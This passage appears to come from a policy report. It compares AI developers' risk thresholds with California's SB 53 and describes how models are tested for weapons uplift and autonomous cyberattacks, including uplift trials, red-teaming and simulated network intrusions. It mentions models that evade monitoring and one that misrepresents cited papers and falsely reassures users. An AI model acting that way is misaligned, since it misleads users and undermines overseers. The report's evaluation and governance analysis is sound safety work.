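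One objection is that most of these inputs are guesses. Very few groups have ever attempted such an attack, so past attacks give little basis for estimating how many will try or succeed. A published figure of 40 would look like a measurement, and a developer that wanted to release the model could choose inputs that keep the figure low.

But thresholds stated in words depend on the same guesses. Google DeepMind's thresholds for weapons and cyberattacks refer to "additional expected harm at severe scale", which is the calculation above without the numbers. OpenAI estimates the probability and severity of harm but gives no figures in its framework. A commentary on its 2025 thresholds, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, complained that the one for biological and chemical weapons could mean enabling 0.01% of novices or all of them. Among 10,000 would-be attackers, the number made capable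 could be anywhere from one to 10,000.

The reply is convincing for weapons, as long as the developer publishes a range and identifies the assumption that affects it most. It is less convincing for a model that escapes control, because there is hardly any history to estimate a rate from. xAI admits that the probability of particular scenarios of this kind is difficult to predict. It seems more honest to base the threshold for these scenarios on what a developer cannot rule out than to invent a percentage.

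### The companies' current thresholds

The table summarises the thresholds in Anthropic's July 2026 policy, Google DeepMind's April 2026 framework, xAI's June 2026 framework, the second version of Meta's framework, and OpenAI's compliance framework. A "hardened" target is a well-defended one.

| Company | Chemical and biological weapons | Cyber operations | Autonomous action | What crossing a threshold triggers |
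|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Significant help for people with basic technical training; separately, replacing the rare experts needed for novel weapons | None in this policy | Ability to commit sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely | For weapons, filters, access controls and security against theft; for sabotage, a published account of abilities, monitoring and risk |
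| OpenAI | Tier 2: helps novices create known threats. Tier 3: helps experts create new ones, or completes the whole process without people | Tier 2: automates attacks on reasonably hardened targets. Tier 3: attacks hardened targets in new ways, given only a goal | Tier 2: does expert-level work and reliably evades detection. Tier 3: outperforms the best experts, and monitoring cannot rule out evasion | No fixed response for each tier; no release while the remaining risk is above an acceptable level |
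| Google DeepMind | Helps attackers with low to medium resources do "significant" or "severe" harm | Helps enough with major attacks to add severe harm | Enough stealth and awareness that the company cannot rule out a serious loss of human control | A review of the remaining risk before outside release; for severe levels, also a written safety argument and a recommended level of security |
| Meta | Helps small, less skilled groups do complex work; helps skilled groups make high-impact or novel agents | Makes major attacks much cheaper; finds flaws that would take experts a month; scales up fraud and extortion | Undermines the company's ability to evaluate a model or monitor it in use | High: no release until safeguards reduce the risk to moderate. Critical: development also depends on acceptable risk |
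| xAI | Names the risk but defines no level | Names the risk but defines no level | Names the risk but defines no level | No release unless the company judges the risk acceptable |

Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all separate help with known weapons from help with new ones, and the distinction affects how a company responds. When a model crosses Anthropic's line for novel weapons, the company extends its existing protections to more uses of the model and advises policymakers on early detection. It recommends much stronger security for the whole industry but doesn't promise to adopt it alone. At its strictest level, Meta will protect the model's weights only as far as is "technically feasible and commercially practicable".

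Crossing even the highest threshold does not necessarily stop a release. In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that its model Astra had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. The wording of that level closely matches Tier 3 in the table. OpenAI paused any internal work with the model that did not yet meet stricter security controls, and it extended monitoring to every use of the model as an agent. On 1 September, it concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model had reached the Critical level. Two days later it released the model with stronger protections, according to its *Safety overview* (2026). The threshold changed the conditions of the release and may have delayed it.

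### Which documents the companies wrote for SB 53

Two companies keep separate documents for the law and for their own policy. OpenAI has designated its *Frontier Governance Framework* as its framework under California's SB 53 and also uses it for the European Union's code of practice. Its older *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which contains the Critical level, still sets out the company's own approach and may go further than the law. Anthropic wrote a Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53, with a tiered system that covers cyberattacks, weapons, sabotage and loss of control. It describes its *Responsible Scaling Policy* as voluntary.

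The other three companies each have one main framework. xAI stated in its December 2025 version, also titled *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework*, that it complied with SB 53 and set out "quantitative thresholds". The June 2026 version takes its risk categories from the European code, and its account of risk management refers to "risk tiers" without defining them. Google DeepMind's framework dates from 2024, and its current version refers to SB 53 only through a link to Anthropic's compliance page. Meta's introduction doesn't mention the law, but Meta promises to give the authorities summaries of risk from internal use, much as the law requires.

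The separation matters because the law requires Anthropic to follow its statutory framework. If the company ignored a threshold that appeared only in its voluntary policy, it could argue that it had broken no law. An attorney general could answer that the act defines a framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols" for managing catastrophic risk, and that the voluntary policy fits that definition whatever the company calls it. Anthropic's best reply is that the policy uses a different meaning of catastrophic risk, which is true, and that the law requires only one framework. That reply seems reasonable as long as the compliance document is complete on its own.

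### Where the thresholds and the statute do not match

Some companies set their thresholds at far larger disasters than the law does. In the *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Anthropic's voluntary policy reserves the term "catastrophic risk" for harms such as existential threats, and its threshold for novel weapons concerns events at least as bad as COVID-19. A gas attack that killed 300 people would far exceed the law's threshold but fall far below both companies' thresholds.

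Google DeepMind does not define "severe" with a number. In April 2026 it added a lower level for weapons that could do significant harm, which narrows the gap with the statute, but it added no such level for cyberattacks. A cyberattack that did $1.5 billion of damage would count under the statute, yet Google DeepMind might not consider it severe.

OpenAI's compliance framework uses the statutory figures but refers to "greater than 50 fatalities", while the law also counts serious injuries. OpenAI introduces the figure with "including", so it could still assess an attack that mostly injured people, but a tester who relied on the number alone would miss such an attack.

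OpenAI's tiers also leave a gap in how they treat help to experts. A model that "lowers barriers to experts" falls in Tier 1, the lowest weapons tier. Helping experts moves a model to Tier 3 only if it helps them develop a new threat. A model that helped a trained microbiologist produce a known pathogen could therefore stay in Tier 1, although the state laws have no exception for skilled attackers. Meta covers this case with a scenario in which a well-resourced, skilled group produces an existing high-impact agent.

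The laws also list nuclear and radiological weapons, but Anthropic's and Meta's weapons thresholds cover only chemical and biological ones. OpenAI says that it cannot fully study nuclear weapons outside a classified setting and that attackers would struggle to obtain fissile material. These reasons apply much more strongly to a nuclear bomb than to a device that scatters stolen radioactive material, because such a device needs no fissile material.

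The largest mismatch is over crimes a model commits on its own. OpenAI names murder, assault, extortion and theft in its definition of loss of control, but its tiers measure how independently a model works and how well it deceives and evades. Meta has a scenario for large-scale fraud and extortion, but its examples mostly involve scam centres, where people commit the crime with a model's help. None of the five has a separate threshold for violence.

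A developer could argue that its other thresholds already cover large crimes, because these require general abilities such as hacking or long periods of independent work. This argument works fairly well for an agent that robs a bank by breaking into its computers, but less well for one that telephones thousands of pensioners and talks them out of their savings. The second agent would need neither hacking skills nor any ability to hide from its developer.

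In other areas, the companies' thresholds cover more than the law does. Google DeepMind's cyber threshold includes help to human hackers, which the crime provision leaves out. Anthropic and Google DeepMind also have thresholds for models that automate AI research, which the statutory list does not mention.

These differences affect what a developer can truthfully publish. California requires thresholds for abilities that "could pose a catastrophic risk" as the statute defines it, so a model can stay below every company threshold and still pose a catastrophic risk under the law. Before reporting that it found no catastrophic risk, a developer should check its thresholds against each part of the legal definition and separately assess anything they don't cover.

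### Changing a threshold

According to the text in AGORA, a large developer must review its framework at least once a year and publish any material change, with its justification, within 30 days. The framework must also describe what prompts an update. OpenAI's triggers include changes in the law, new model capabilities and incidents elsewhere in the industry, and the company keeps a changelog with its reasons for material updates. Google DeepMind also reviews its framework early if it has reason to think the framework is no longer adequate.

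The act does not define "material". Raising the level at which a model counts as dangerous is surely a material change, while correcting a spelling mistake is not. Changing the baseline from 2021 tools to 2023 models should also count, even if the threshold's wording stays the same, because a model would then have to do more to show the same uplift.

The 30 days allowed for publishing a change could lead to another dispute. Suppose a developer raises a threshold on 1 March, releases a model on 5 March that would have crossed the old threshold, and publishes the change on 31 March. The developer could argue that it met the deadline, while an attorney general could argue that it had to comply with the framework that was public on 5 March. The attorney general's reading seems better, since otherwise a company could excuse almost any breach by changing the rule afterwards and publishing the change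 within 30 days. Anthropic avoids this problem in its voluntary policy by promising to publish each new version on or before the day it takes effect.

### The dispute over developers setting their own limits

Critics object that the company that sets the danger threshold also profits when its model stays below it. They can point to past changes in safety commitments. When Anthropic released Claude 4 Opus in 2025, Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* argued that the company might have abandoned one of its earliest promises. Anthropic's changelog shows that in March 2025 it had dropped a commitment to define the tests for the next safety level before developing models at the current one.

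A larger change followed in February 2026, when Anthropic rewrote the policy. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* points out that some measures Anthropic had promised to take on its own became recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic defends the change by arguing that risk depends on every developer. If one company pauses while others continue, it says, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the company that paused loses its chance to do safety research.

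This is a serious argument against a developer pausing alone, but every developer can make it, and if they all act on it, none will pause. Google DeepMind applies similar reasoning to individual releases, and may treat the added risk of its own model as low if a rival's equally capable model has weaker safeguards. That might be sensible for deciding on a release, but the statute makes no such allowance for rivals' models.

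OpenAI's critics make a similar complaint about which risks it tracks. In 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion, saying it did not fit the company's definition of severe harm. Zvi Mowshowitz called this reason "entirely unpersuasive" in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*. SB 53 would not have required OpenAI to keep the category, since persuasion isn't on the statutory list. OpenAI's newer compliance framework covers harmful manipulation, a risk in the European code, but sets no levels for it.

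Developers have good reason to revise thresholds, because they often write them years before the relevant models exist. Anthropic changed its threshold for automated AI research in April and again in July 2026, and admitted that it "has proven difficult to operationalize". Some details should stay private. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) found that Anthropic had not explained how it defined its earlier thresholds and had shared its list of worrying weapons capabilities only with selected organisations. Publishing the list might help attackers, but explaining how the company chose the thresholds probably would not.

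When a company changes a danger threshold, the timing is the best clue to whether it is correcting a mistake or trying to get a product released. A company gains little by moving a threshold that no model is near, but the same change looks commercially motivated if a model is about to cross. A useful justification would therefore list which current models would cross the old threshold and which would cross the new one. The California act doesn't require that comparison or set a standard for an adequate reason.

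An analysis of the April revision, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, called it an improvement but found that the company still relied on its own judgement, with limited accountability to outsiders. Anthropic itself writes that third parties should probably decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe and whether those arguments are good enough. Singer and colleagues count the level of detail California should expect in a framework among the early choices that will shape how the state manages these risks for years.

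## Testing for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons

Once a developer has set its thresholds, it has to test each new model against them. Developers use five kinds of test for weapons help. From cheapest to most expensive, they are knowledge questions, troubleshooting questions, multi-step computer tasks, expert red-teaming (specialists trying to get dangerous help out of the model) and controlled trials that compare people who have the model with people who do not. A laboratory trial can take a summer, while a set of questions takes an afternoon. But the trial is much closer to what the state laws address, because it measures what people manage to do with the model rather than how well the model answers questions.

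Developers run many of these tests on a "helpful-only" version of the model, without the usual safeguards, because the public version refuses many questions about weapons and a refusal doesn't show whether the model could answer. Refusals can also change after release. The biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio has a benchmark of 542 biology prompts that measures only whether a model refuses or answers. In SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026), the share of harmless prompts that one Anthropic model answered rose from about 37% to about 57% in early November, presumably with no change in its knowledge of biology.

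### Knowledge and troubleshooting questions

Multiple-choice questions are the cheapest test. The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, a well-known set from 2024, has 3,668 questions on biology, chemistry and computer security, including 408 on chemistry. The questions cover knowledge that borders on weapons work, because questions about the weapons themselves would have spread dangerous information. A computer marks the answers in minutes, and random guessing scores about 25%.

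A model that scores low on a test of basic virology is unlikely to guide anyone through a virology project. Evaluators can conclude little from a high score, because the model may have seen the questions during training and because much of the material is in textbooks, so the state laws' exclusion for public information would cover it.

Troubleshooting questions are closer to what someone at a laboratory bench would ask. In the Virology Capabilities Test, each question describes an experiment, often with a photograph, and asks what went wrong or what to do next. According to TakeoverBench's *Biological weapons development*, a page that tracks models' scores, the questions cover knowledge that matters for competent laboratory work and is hard to find on the web. The test has 322 questions, and a model gets credit for a question only if it picks every correct statement and no wrong one. Virologists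 with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions from their own specialties. TakeoverBench lists Claude Opus 4.5 at 48%, and Anthropic reports 58% in its system card for Claude Mythos 5.1.

Scores like these are good evidence that a model's advice on a single laboratory problem is at least as good as an expert's, which is one possible meaning of "expert-level assistance" in the statutes. They are weaker evidence that the model would help a novice, because specialists wrote the questions in technical language and picked out the relevant details. A novice may not know which details to mention and may not notice when the answer is wrong.

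Small differences between models' scores also mean little. When Anthropic updated the software that runs the test but left the models unchanged, Claude Opus 5's score fell from 59% to 55% and Claude Mythos 5's rose from 56% to 59%, reversing their order.

### Multi-step computer tasks

In these tests, the model works for hours as an agent on one part of a project, with software tools and sometimes a powerful processor. An automatic grader or an outside company then scores the finished product. Anthropic's card for Mythos 5.1 has several:

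| Task | What Anthropic compares the score with | Result for Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Plan how to acquire a pathogen (two versions) | Its own mark of 0.80 | 0.81 and 0.87 |
| Design DNA orders that would pass suppliers' safety screening | "Low concern" mark: success for all 10 pathogens | Met every criterion for 1 of 10 |
| Predict how RNA sequences score on an undisclosed measurement | 57 human specialists | Above the 90th percentile |
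| Design new RNA sequences that score highly | The same specialists | Above the 75th percentile |
| Predict which altered shells of a harmless virus will assemble | Existing specialised software | Better than the software |

The biotechnology company Dyno Therapeutics supplied the RNA and virus-shell tasks and has not published the sequences, so the model could not have memorised the answers. Dyno's specialists had two to three hours for the RNA task. Each model had two hours of computer time and made eight attempts, and one of Mythos 5.1's attempts at prediction beat every human. The average over all eight attempts is a fairer measure of ability, though an attacker could also try eight times.

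A task like this can show that a model completes part of the work without a person. The result is misleading if the grader cannot distinguish a working design from one that only looks right. Anthropic acknowledges that its DNA-screening grader may reject valid designs and pass ones that would not function, and it plans to drop the test. Even with sound grading, these tasks test only work done on a computer. Anthropic calls success at the RNA and virus-shell tasks "necessary but insufficient" as a sign that a model can design biological agents.

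### Expert red-teaming

Automated tests cover only the steps that somebody thought of in advance. In expert red-teaming, specialists in fields such as virology or chemical defence take the model through a whole attack scenario and rate its uplift, meaning how much it helped. For Mythos 5.1, they scored uplift from 0 (nothing beyond textbooks and simple searches) to 4 (insight that few experts could offer). They also scored how feasible the resulting scenario was, from 0 to 3.

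The biologists gave the model a median uplift score of 2, meaning it saved an expert meaningful time and filled gaps in the expert's knowledge of neighbouring fields. Two chemists rated it comparable to a knowledgeable expert, while a third gave it 0. No expert has yet rated any Anthropic model as equal to a world-leading specialist.

A small panel can reveal a danger that nobody had thought to test for, but it cannot measure uplift precisely. The chemists' ratings span most of the scale, and they may depend as much on who asked the questions, and how, as on the model. Experts also have to guess how they would have done without the model, and they are poor stand-ins for novices. Anthropic found that users who knew how to challenge the model caught its errors, while others carried them forward.

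Anthropic also ran an exercise with a harmless goal. Five biologists with PhDs, each paired with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to plan a defence against an engineered crop disease. Two of the biologists were plant-disease specialists and three were general microbiologists. The specialists' teams scored slightly higher, but the graders could not reliably tell the two groups' work apart.

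Anthropic takes this as a sign that generalists using the model largely overcome their lack of expertise. That may be right, but there were only five teams and none worked without the model, so the gap between generalists and specialists may have been small even without it.

### Controlled trials

A controlled trial supplies the missing comparison by randomly assigning people to work with or without the model on the same task. Graders score the results without knowing who had the model. If the groups are large enough, differences between the people roughly even out, so a large gap in the results is probably due to the model.

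In the cheaper trials, participants only give written answers. In January 2024, OpenAI published a trial of GPT-4 with 100 people, half biologists with doctorates and half students. On a ten-point scale, the model raised the accuracy of the experts' answers by 0.88 points and the students' by 0.25. Neither gain was statistically significant.

The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) describes a smaller trial that Anthropic ran in 2025. Groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had only basic internet resources, and the others also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. According to the system card, people with Claude Opus 4 averaged 63%, and the control group averaged 25%. Anthropic released that model with stricter protections, saying it could no longer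 confidently rule out uplift to people with basic scientific backgrounds. The institute listed no uplift trial for the other six developers it compared, apparently not counting OpenAI's older one.

Someone who can write a good plan may still be unable to carry it out. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), Hong, Kleinman and colleagues tested this directly with the largest public trial of its kind. They recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, none with more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. Their five tasks together resembled making a virus from its genetic sequence, but used a harmless virus. They received training in safety and chatbot use, but none in the laboratory work itself.

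The researchers gave 77 participants the latest chatbots from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous questions. The other 76 had the internet with chatbots and AI search summaries blocked, which is the right comparison for the state laws.

The researchers decided in advance that their main measure would be completion of the three central tasks. Four of the 77 people with chatbots (5.2%) completed them, as did five of the 76 without (6.6%), and the difference was not statistically significant. People with chatbots did better at four of the five individual tasks, but none of these differences was significant either. The closest to significance was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with chatbots and 55.3% without.

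Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the gap in success at growing cells was statistically significant (79.7% against 62.5%). But this result is only suggestive, because the comparison leaves out everyone who dropped out and is one of several the researchers made.

The trial also gives a reason to distrust people's own estimates of how much a model helps. Between the second week and the eighth, participants without chatbots became more convinced that one would have helped them, while those with chatbots became less convinced that the chatbots were helping. In Anthropic's crop-disease exercise, seven of nine participants said they could not have finished without the model. That may be true, but confirming it would require a comparison group.

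### How many people a trial needs

The laboratory trial could easily have missed a large effect from chatbots because so few people finished. Its main result therefore does not show that chatbots made no difference.

Suppose that 10% of novices complete a task without a model and 20% complete it with one. By convention, researchers accept a 5% risk of finding a difference when there is none, which is the significance level. They want an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, which is the trial's power. These two choices give the multipliers 1.96 and 0.84 in the formula below, and 0.15 is the average of the two success rates. The number of people needed in each group is:

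(1.96 × √(2 × 0.15 × 0.85) + 0.84 × √(0.10 × 0.90 + 0.20 × 0.80))² ÷ (0.20 − 0.10)² ≈ 199

That is nearly 400 people in all. With 76 in each group, the chance of detecting the same doubling falls to about 41%, so the trial would miss it more often than not. Rare successes make matters worse:

| Success without the model | Success with the model | People needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | 435 |
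| 10% | 20% | 199 |
| 20% | 40% | 82 |
| 10% | 30% | 62 |

Hong and colleagues expected 18.8% of people to finish without chatbots and 40.4% to finish with them. About 75 people in each group would have been plenty to detect that difference. But the true rate without chatbots was closer to 6.6%, and detecting a doubling of that rate would take about 320 people in each group.

Small trials can reliably detect only very large effects. With nine people in each group, roughly the size of Anthropic's 2025 trial, researchers have an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the average person with the model outscores about 92% of the control group. A significant result from such a trial deserves attention, but a null result is almost no evidence that the model doesn't help.

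The laboratory trial found no statistically significant difference on its main measure, but the data fit a wide range of effects. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates ran from 0.24 to 2.62, so chatbots might have cut success by three quarters or multiplied it by 2.6. The researchers later pooled all five tasks in one statistical model and estimated that chatbots multiply success at a typical task by about 1.4, with a range of 0.74 to 2.62.

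To show that its model is below a threshold, a developer should therefore compare the threshold with the top of the range. Neither range rules out a 1.5-fold rise in novices' success, the threshold in the gas-attack example. A developer could truthfully write "no significant uplift" in its transparency report, but many readers would take that to mean no uplift.

Counting partial progress gives more information from the same number of people. Hong and colleagues tracked 22 steps within the tasks, and for 21 of them, a larger share of people with chatbots completed the step than people without. These results are weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because anyone who reaches a late step has also passed the earlier ones. In a statistical model that accounted for this order, the estimated probability of a real benefit was between 81% and 96%, depending on the task.

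No public laboratory trial of this size appears to have tested a model from 2026, so the best evidence about what novices can do in a laboratory comes from models more than a year old. In April, Anthropic reported two uplift trials in its card for Claude Mythos Preview, one on virology protocols and one on catastrophic biological scenarios. It has since written that it may skip such trials for models that do not advance the frontier.

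### Whether laboratory skill is still the main barrier

Many biosecurity researchers think that weapons work depends on tacit knowledge, the skill that people learn by watching and practising and cannot easily write down. If they are right, a novice may still be unable to do the work even with a chatbot that answers every question correctly. They can point to Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult with plenty of money and trained scientists, which tried for years to make biological weapons and is not known to have killed anyone with them.

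The laboratory trial looks like further support. Participants could use OpenAI's o3, which had outscored 94% of expert virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, but almost nobody finished. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single chatbot, perhaps because watching someone handle cells teaches more than reading about it. Specialists and skilled forecasters had predicted that 27% of people with chatbots would finish, about five times the actual figure.

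But some details of the trial suggest otherwise. Growing cells was expected to be hard because it relies on practised skill, yet more than half of the untrained people managed it with only the internet. Assembling DNA proved much harder, and the chatbots often produced wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials for it. Better models could fix these errors, which are failures of knowledge and reasoning rather than dexterity.

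The trial was also harder than a real attempt in some ways and easier in others. Participants had only 156 hours in the laboratory and four hours of training with chatbots, and 40% of those who had chatbots never gave them a picture of their work. A determined attacker could take longer and use a newer model. But the researchers supplied the laboratory and the materials, split the work into separate tasks and simplified some of them. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as an estimate of the worst case.

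The skill required probably remains a real barrier for complete beginners, though nobody has measured how large that barrier is with current models. It is a much smaller barrier for people who already have laboratory training. The red-teaming of Mythos 5.1 suggests that these people benefit most from a model, because they know enough to catch its mistakes.

### How Anthropic reached its 2026 findings

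Anthropic's system cards show how a developer turns such mixed evidence into a finding. The company calls its threshold for known weapons CB-1 and its threshold for novel weapons CB-2.

For known weapons, Anthropic treats Mythos 5.1 as if it passes CB-1, as a precaution. The company writes that it is difficult to say with full confidence whether the model does, but that its high virology scores mean it might. Anthropic takes the same precaution with Claude Opus 5.5 in that model's *System Card* (2026), dated 22 September. If the company is wrong, the main downside is unnecessary safeguards.

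Uncertainty has not been enough to trigger CB-2, the threshold for novel weapons. In June, Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5 did not cross it but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also thought that, without safeguards, the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

Mythos 5.1 then passed at least the company's first mark on each automated test relevant to novel weapons, but Anthropic still found that it fell short. Anthropic based this finding on what people saw in red-teaming and the crop-disease exercise. The model rarely produced original ideas, and it reassured users about obstacles until they challenged it. It sometimes misrepresented the papers it cited and gave figures that turned out to be guesses. Opus 5.5 was no better on several of these weaknesses, so Anthropic reached the same finding about it in September.

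By November, Anthropic's exercises had grown to 16 participants in each of two scenarios. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the results for Claude Mythos 5.2. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. The teams had 16 hours, or two working days, so the estimate implies that the model made them about seven times faster. But no submission scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model still showed "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment".

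Anthropic again found that its model did not reach CB-2. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the public gets Fable, which is the same model as Mythos but with strong biology safeguards, and biomedical organisations can apply for Mythos.

Mowshowitz agreed with the finding but asked what higher number would have crossed the threshold. He also doubted that the method would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability. An outside assessment, *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, also noted that the finding depended on human-run evaluations.

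Anthropic has no good answer yet to the question about numbers. It lists weaknesses rather than scores, so outsiders can't tell how much better the model's judgement would have to become. They can, however, look for those weaknesses in the next card. They should also check that the threshold hasn't changed, since Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, records an update to the threshold for novel weapons.

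As with any company threshold, falling short of CB-2 does not settle the legal question. A score of 3 on Anthropic's red-teaming scale means "expert-level, operationally specific guidance", which is very close to the statutory wording. Two chemists rated Mythos 5.1 at about that level. The answer also depends on how foreseeable an attack is and how well the safeguards work. Anthropic believes its protections make the risk from known weapons "low, but still not negligible".

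### Chemical, radiological and nuclear tests

Almost all the published detail concerns biology. Every automated weapons test in the Mythos 5.1 card is biological, and chemistry appears only in the red-teaming. Anthropic says it focused on biological weapons first because of their potential consequences. This makes sense for a company worried about pandemics, but the state laws also cover attacks that harm far fewer people. Aum Shinrikyo's 1995 sarin attack on the Tokyo subway killed at least 13 people and severely injured about 50, which together would pass the statutory threshold.

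Chemical trials are also awkward to run and to publish. An international treaty bans the development of chemical weapons, so a trial has to use a harmless process of similar difficulty. Publishing which process stood in for which weapon, and where participants got stuck, would show attackers which steps to work on. A developer can publish the number of participants, the success rates and how it chose the comparison group without that danger.

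A private company often cannot write a test for help with nuclear weapons. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, information about the design of nuclear weapons is secret from the moment it exists, whoever produces it, unless the US government declassifies it. Staff without security clearances therefore cannot see the correct answers, and an official who confirmed that a model's answer was right could be revealing a secret.

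The federal government therefore does some of this work itself. A presidential memorandum of October 2024 directed the Department of Energy to develop tests of AI models for nuclear and radiological risks, including classified tests. The job went mainly to the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the US nuclear arsenal. Its specialists can question a model in a secure setting, compare the answers with classified information and tell the company in general terms what to fix.

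Anthropic began working with the agency in 2024. In August 2025, the company announced a filter that the two had built together, which separated worrying nuclear conversations from harmless ones with 96% accuracy in early tests. That figure measures how well the filter works, and there is no comparable public figure for how much the model itself could help someone build a weapon.

This secrecy limits what the state laws can achieve. A developer can disclose that classified testing took place and who carried it out, but a state official without a clearance cannot check the result. This gap matters less for nuclear bombs than it might seem, because the main obstacle to building one is getting the fissile material, not designing the weapon. In the 1960s, a US weapons laboratory asked three young physicists with no weapons experience to design a bomb from public sources. They produced a credible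 design in about three years, but could not have built it without fissile material.

Radiological weapons seem to get the least public testing, although secrecy is less of an obstacle there. Much of the relevant knowledge is part of ordinary radiation safety and medicine, so a developer could test much of it with unclassified questions and specialists from those fields. The weapons section of the Mythos 5.1 card reports no such test. A developer that tests only biology and chemistry has no evidence that its model gives no expert-level help with radiological weapons.

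## Testing for cyberattacks, extortion, theft and violence by a model acting alone

Weapons tests measure what people achieve with a model's help. For the crimes on the statutory list, the laws cover only what a model does itself, with no meaningful human oversight, so these tests have to exclude human help. Testers give an agent a goal, tools and time, and see how far it gets.

Ability tests measure whether a model can carry out a harmful task when told to, while propensity tests measure whether it does so without being asked. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, calls measuring propensity "a significantly harder scientific problem". In an ability test, a computer can check whether an agent broke into a machine. To measure propensity, testers have to build a situation that gives the model a reason to do harm without making it obvious that the situation is a test.

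The state laws call for evidence of both ability and propensity, because a model can end up committing a crime alone in two ways. A person may give it a criminal goal and leave it to act, and the risk then depends on the model's ability and on whether its safeguards make it refuse. Or the model may commit the crime on its own initiative while pursuing a harmless goal, so its propensity matters too. A developer with convincing evidence that its model lacks the ability could stop there, but developers of the leading models can no longer make that argument for cyberattacks.

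### Simulated networks

A *cyber range* is an imitation of an organisation's computer network, built for practice attacks. Testers give the agent an objective, such as reading a protected file, and leave it to find a way in, collect passwords and move from machine to machine to reach it. They record whether the agent succeeded, how many steps it completed, how long it took and whether anyone helped.

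A range is much harder than a set of separate hacking puzzles, because one failed step can end the attack. Suppose an attack has 32 steps and the agent cannot retry any of them:

90% success at each step: 0.90^32 ≈ 3% success overall

99% success at each step: 0.99^32 ≈ 72% success overall

Real agents can retry, but the arithmetic helps explain why a range can go from nearly impossible to routine within a few months.

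In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, AISI's simulation of an attack on a small, weakly defended company. The attack takes 32 steps, according to the security consultancy Airbus Protect (2026). AISI then built harder simulations in consultation with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Its designers also put the network through a security review (*Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra*, 2026).

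| OpenAI model on Zero Energy | Result | Human help |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Failed every run | None |
| GPT-6 Astra | Succeeded in all 11 completed runs | None |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Succeeded in all 12 runs | None |

A twelfth run of GPT-6 Astra stopped because of an unrelated infrastructure fault, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). Twelve successes in twelve runs is strong evidence despite the small sample. If the true success rate were below about 78%, all twelve runs would succeed less than 5% of the time (0.78^12 ≈ 0.05).

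GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). The article's main reasons for caution are that AISI had switched off the model's cyber safeguards, no security team was defending the network, and a set-up error gave the model a head start. The result therefore doesn't show that the model could get past defenders who were looking for it.

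The test's lack of defenders matters less than it might seem, because many organisations have nobody watching their networks at night. At $50 a run, an attacker could try 100 companies for $5,000 and would need only one to be careless. The National Cyber Security Centre responded that organisations must reassess their resilience now, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026).

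A run's duration differs from *task length*, which usually means how long a task would take a human expert. On AISI's narrower set of cyber tasks, the length of task that leading models can complete alone has been doubling every few months, and AISI found that the doubling has sped up. A cyber result more than a few months old is therefore a poor guide to current models.

Developers also test the hardest individual steps. In its own investigation, OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra could build an attack that took over a computer when its browser opened a file. The model also found several flaws in a well-defended operating system and combined them to gain full control from an ordinary user's account. OpenAI rated the model Critical because of these findings. These findings complement the range results, since an agent on a range may succeed by finding mistakes in the network's setup, without discovering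 any new software flaw.

In a July assessment, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and AISI found that Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, trailed the leading closed American models on cyber ability. AISI also compared closed models with *open-weight* ones, which anyone can download. Two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months for most of 2025.

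The lag between closed and open-weight models affects how to interpret a test with the safeguards off. On a closed model, the test measures a version the public cannot use, but on an open-weight model it comes close to measuring what users will have, because they can remove the safeguards themselves. If the lag holds, an open-weight model could match GPT-6 Astra (released in September 2026) between January and April 2027.

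### Theft and fraud

Tests for theft give an agent simulated money to steal or a simulated business to run. The clearest tests of ability use smart contracts, programs that hold and move cryptocurrency, because testers can copy a real contract onto a private network and count what the agent takes. In February 2026, OpenAI and the investment firm Paradigm published EVMbench, a benchmark of this kind. GPT-5.3-Codex carried out 72% of the thefts, compared with 32% for GPT-5, a model about six months older. OpenAI's best models are now well ahead of GPT-5.3-Codex, so they could probably carry out at least 72%.

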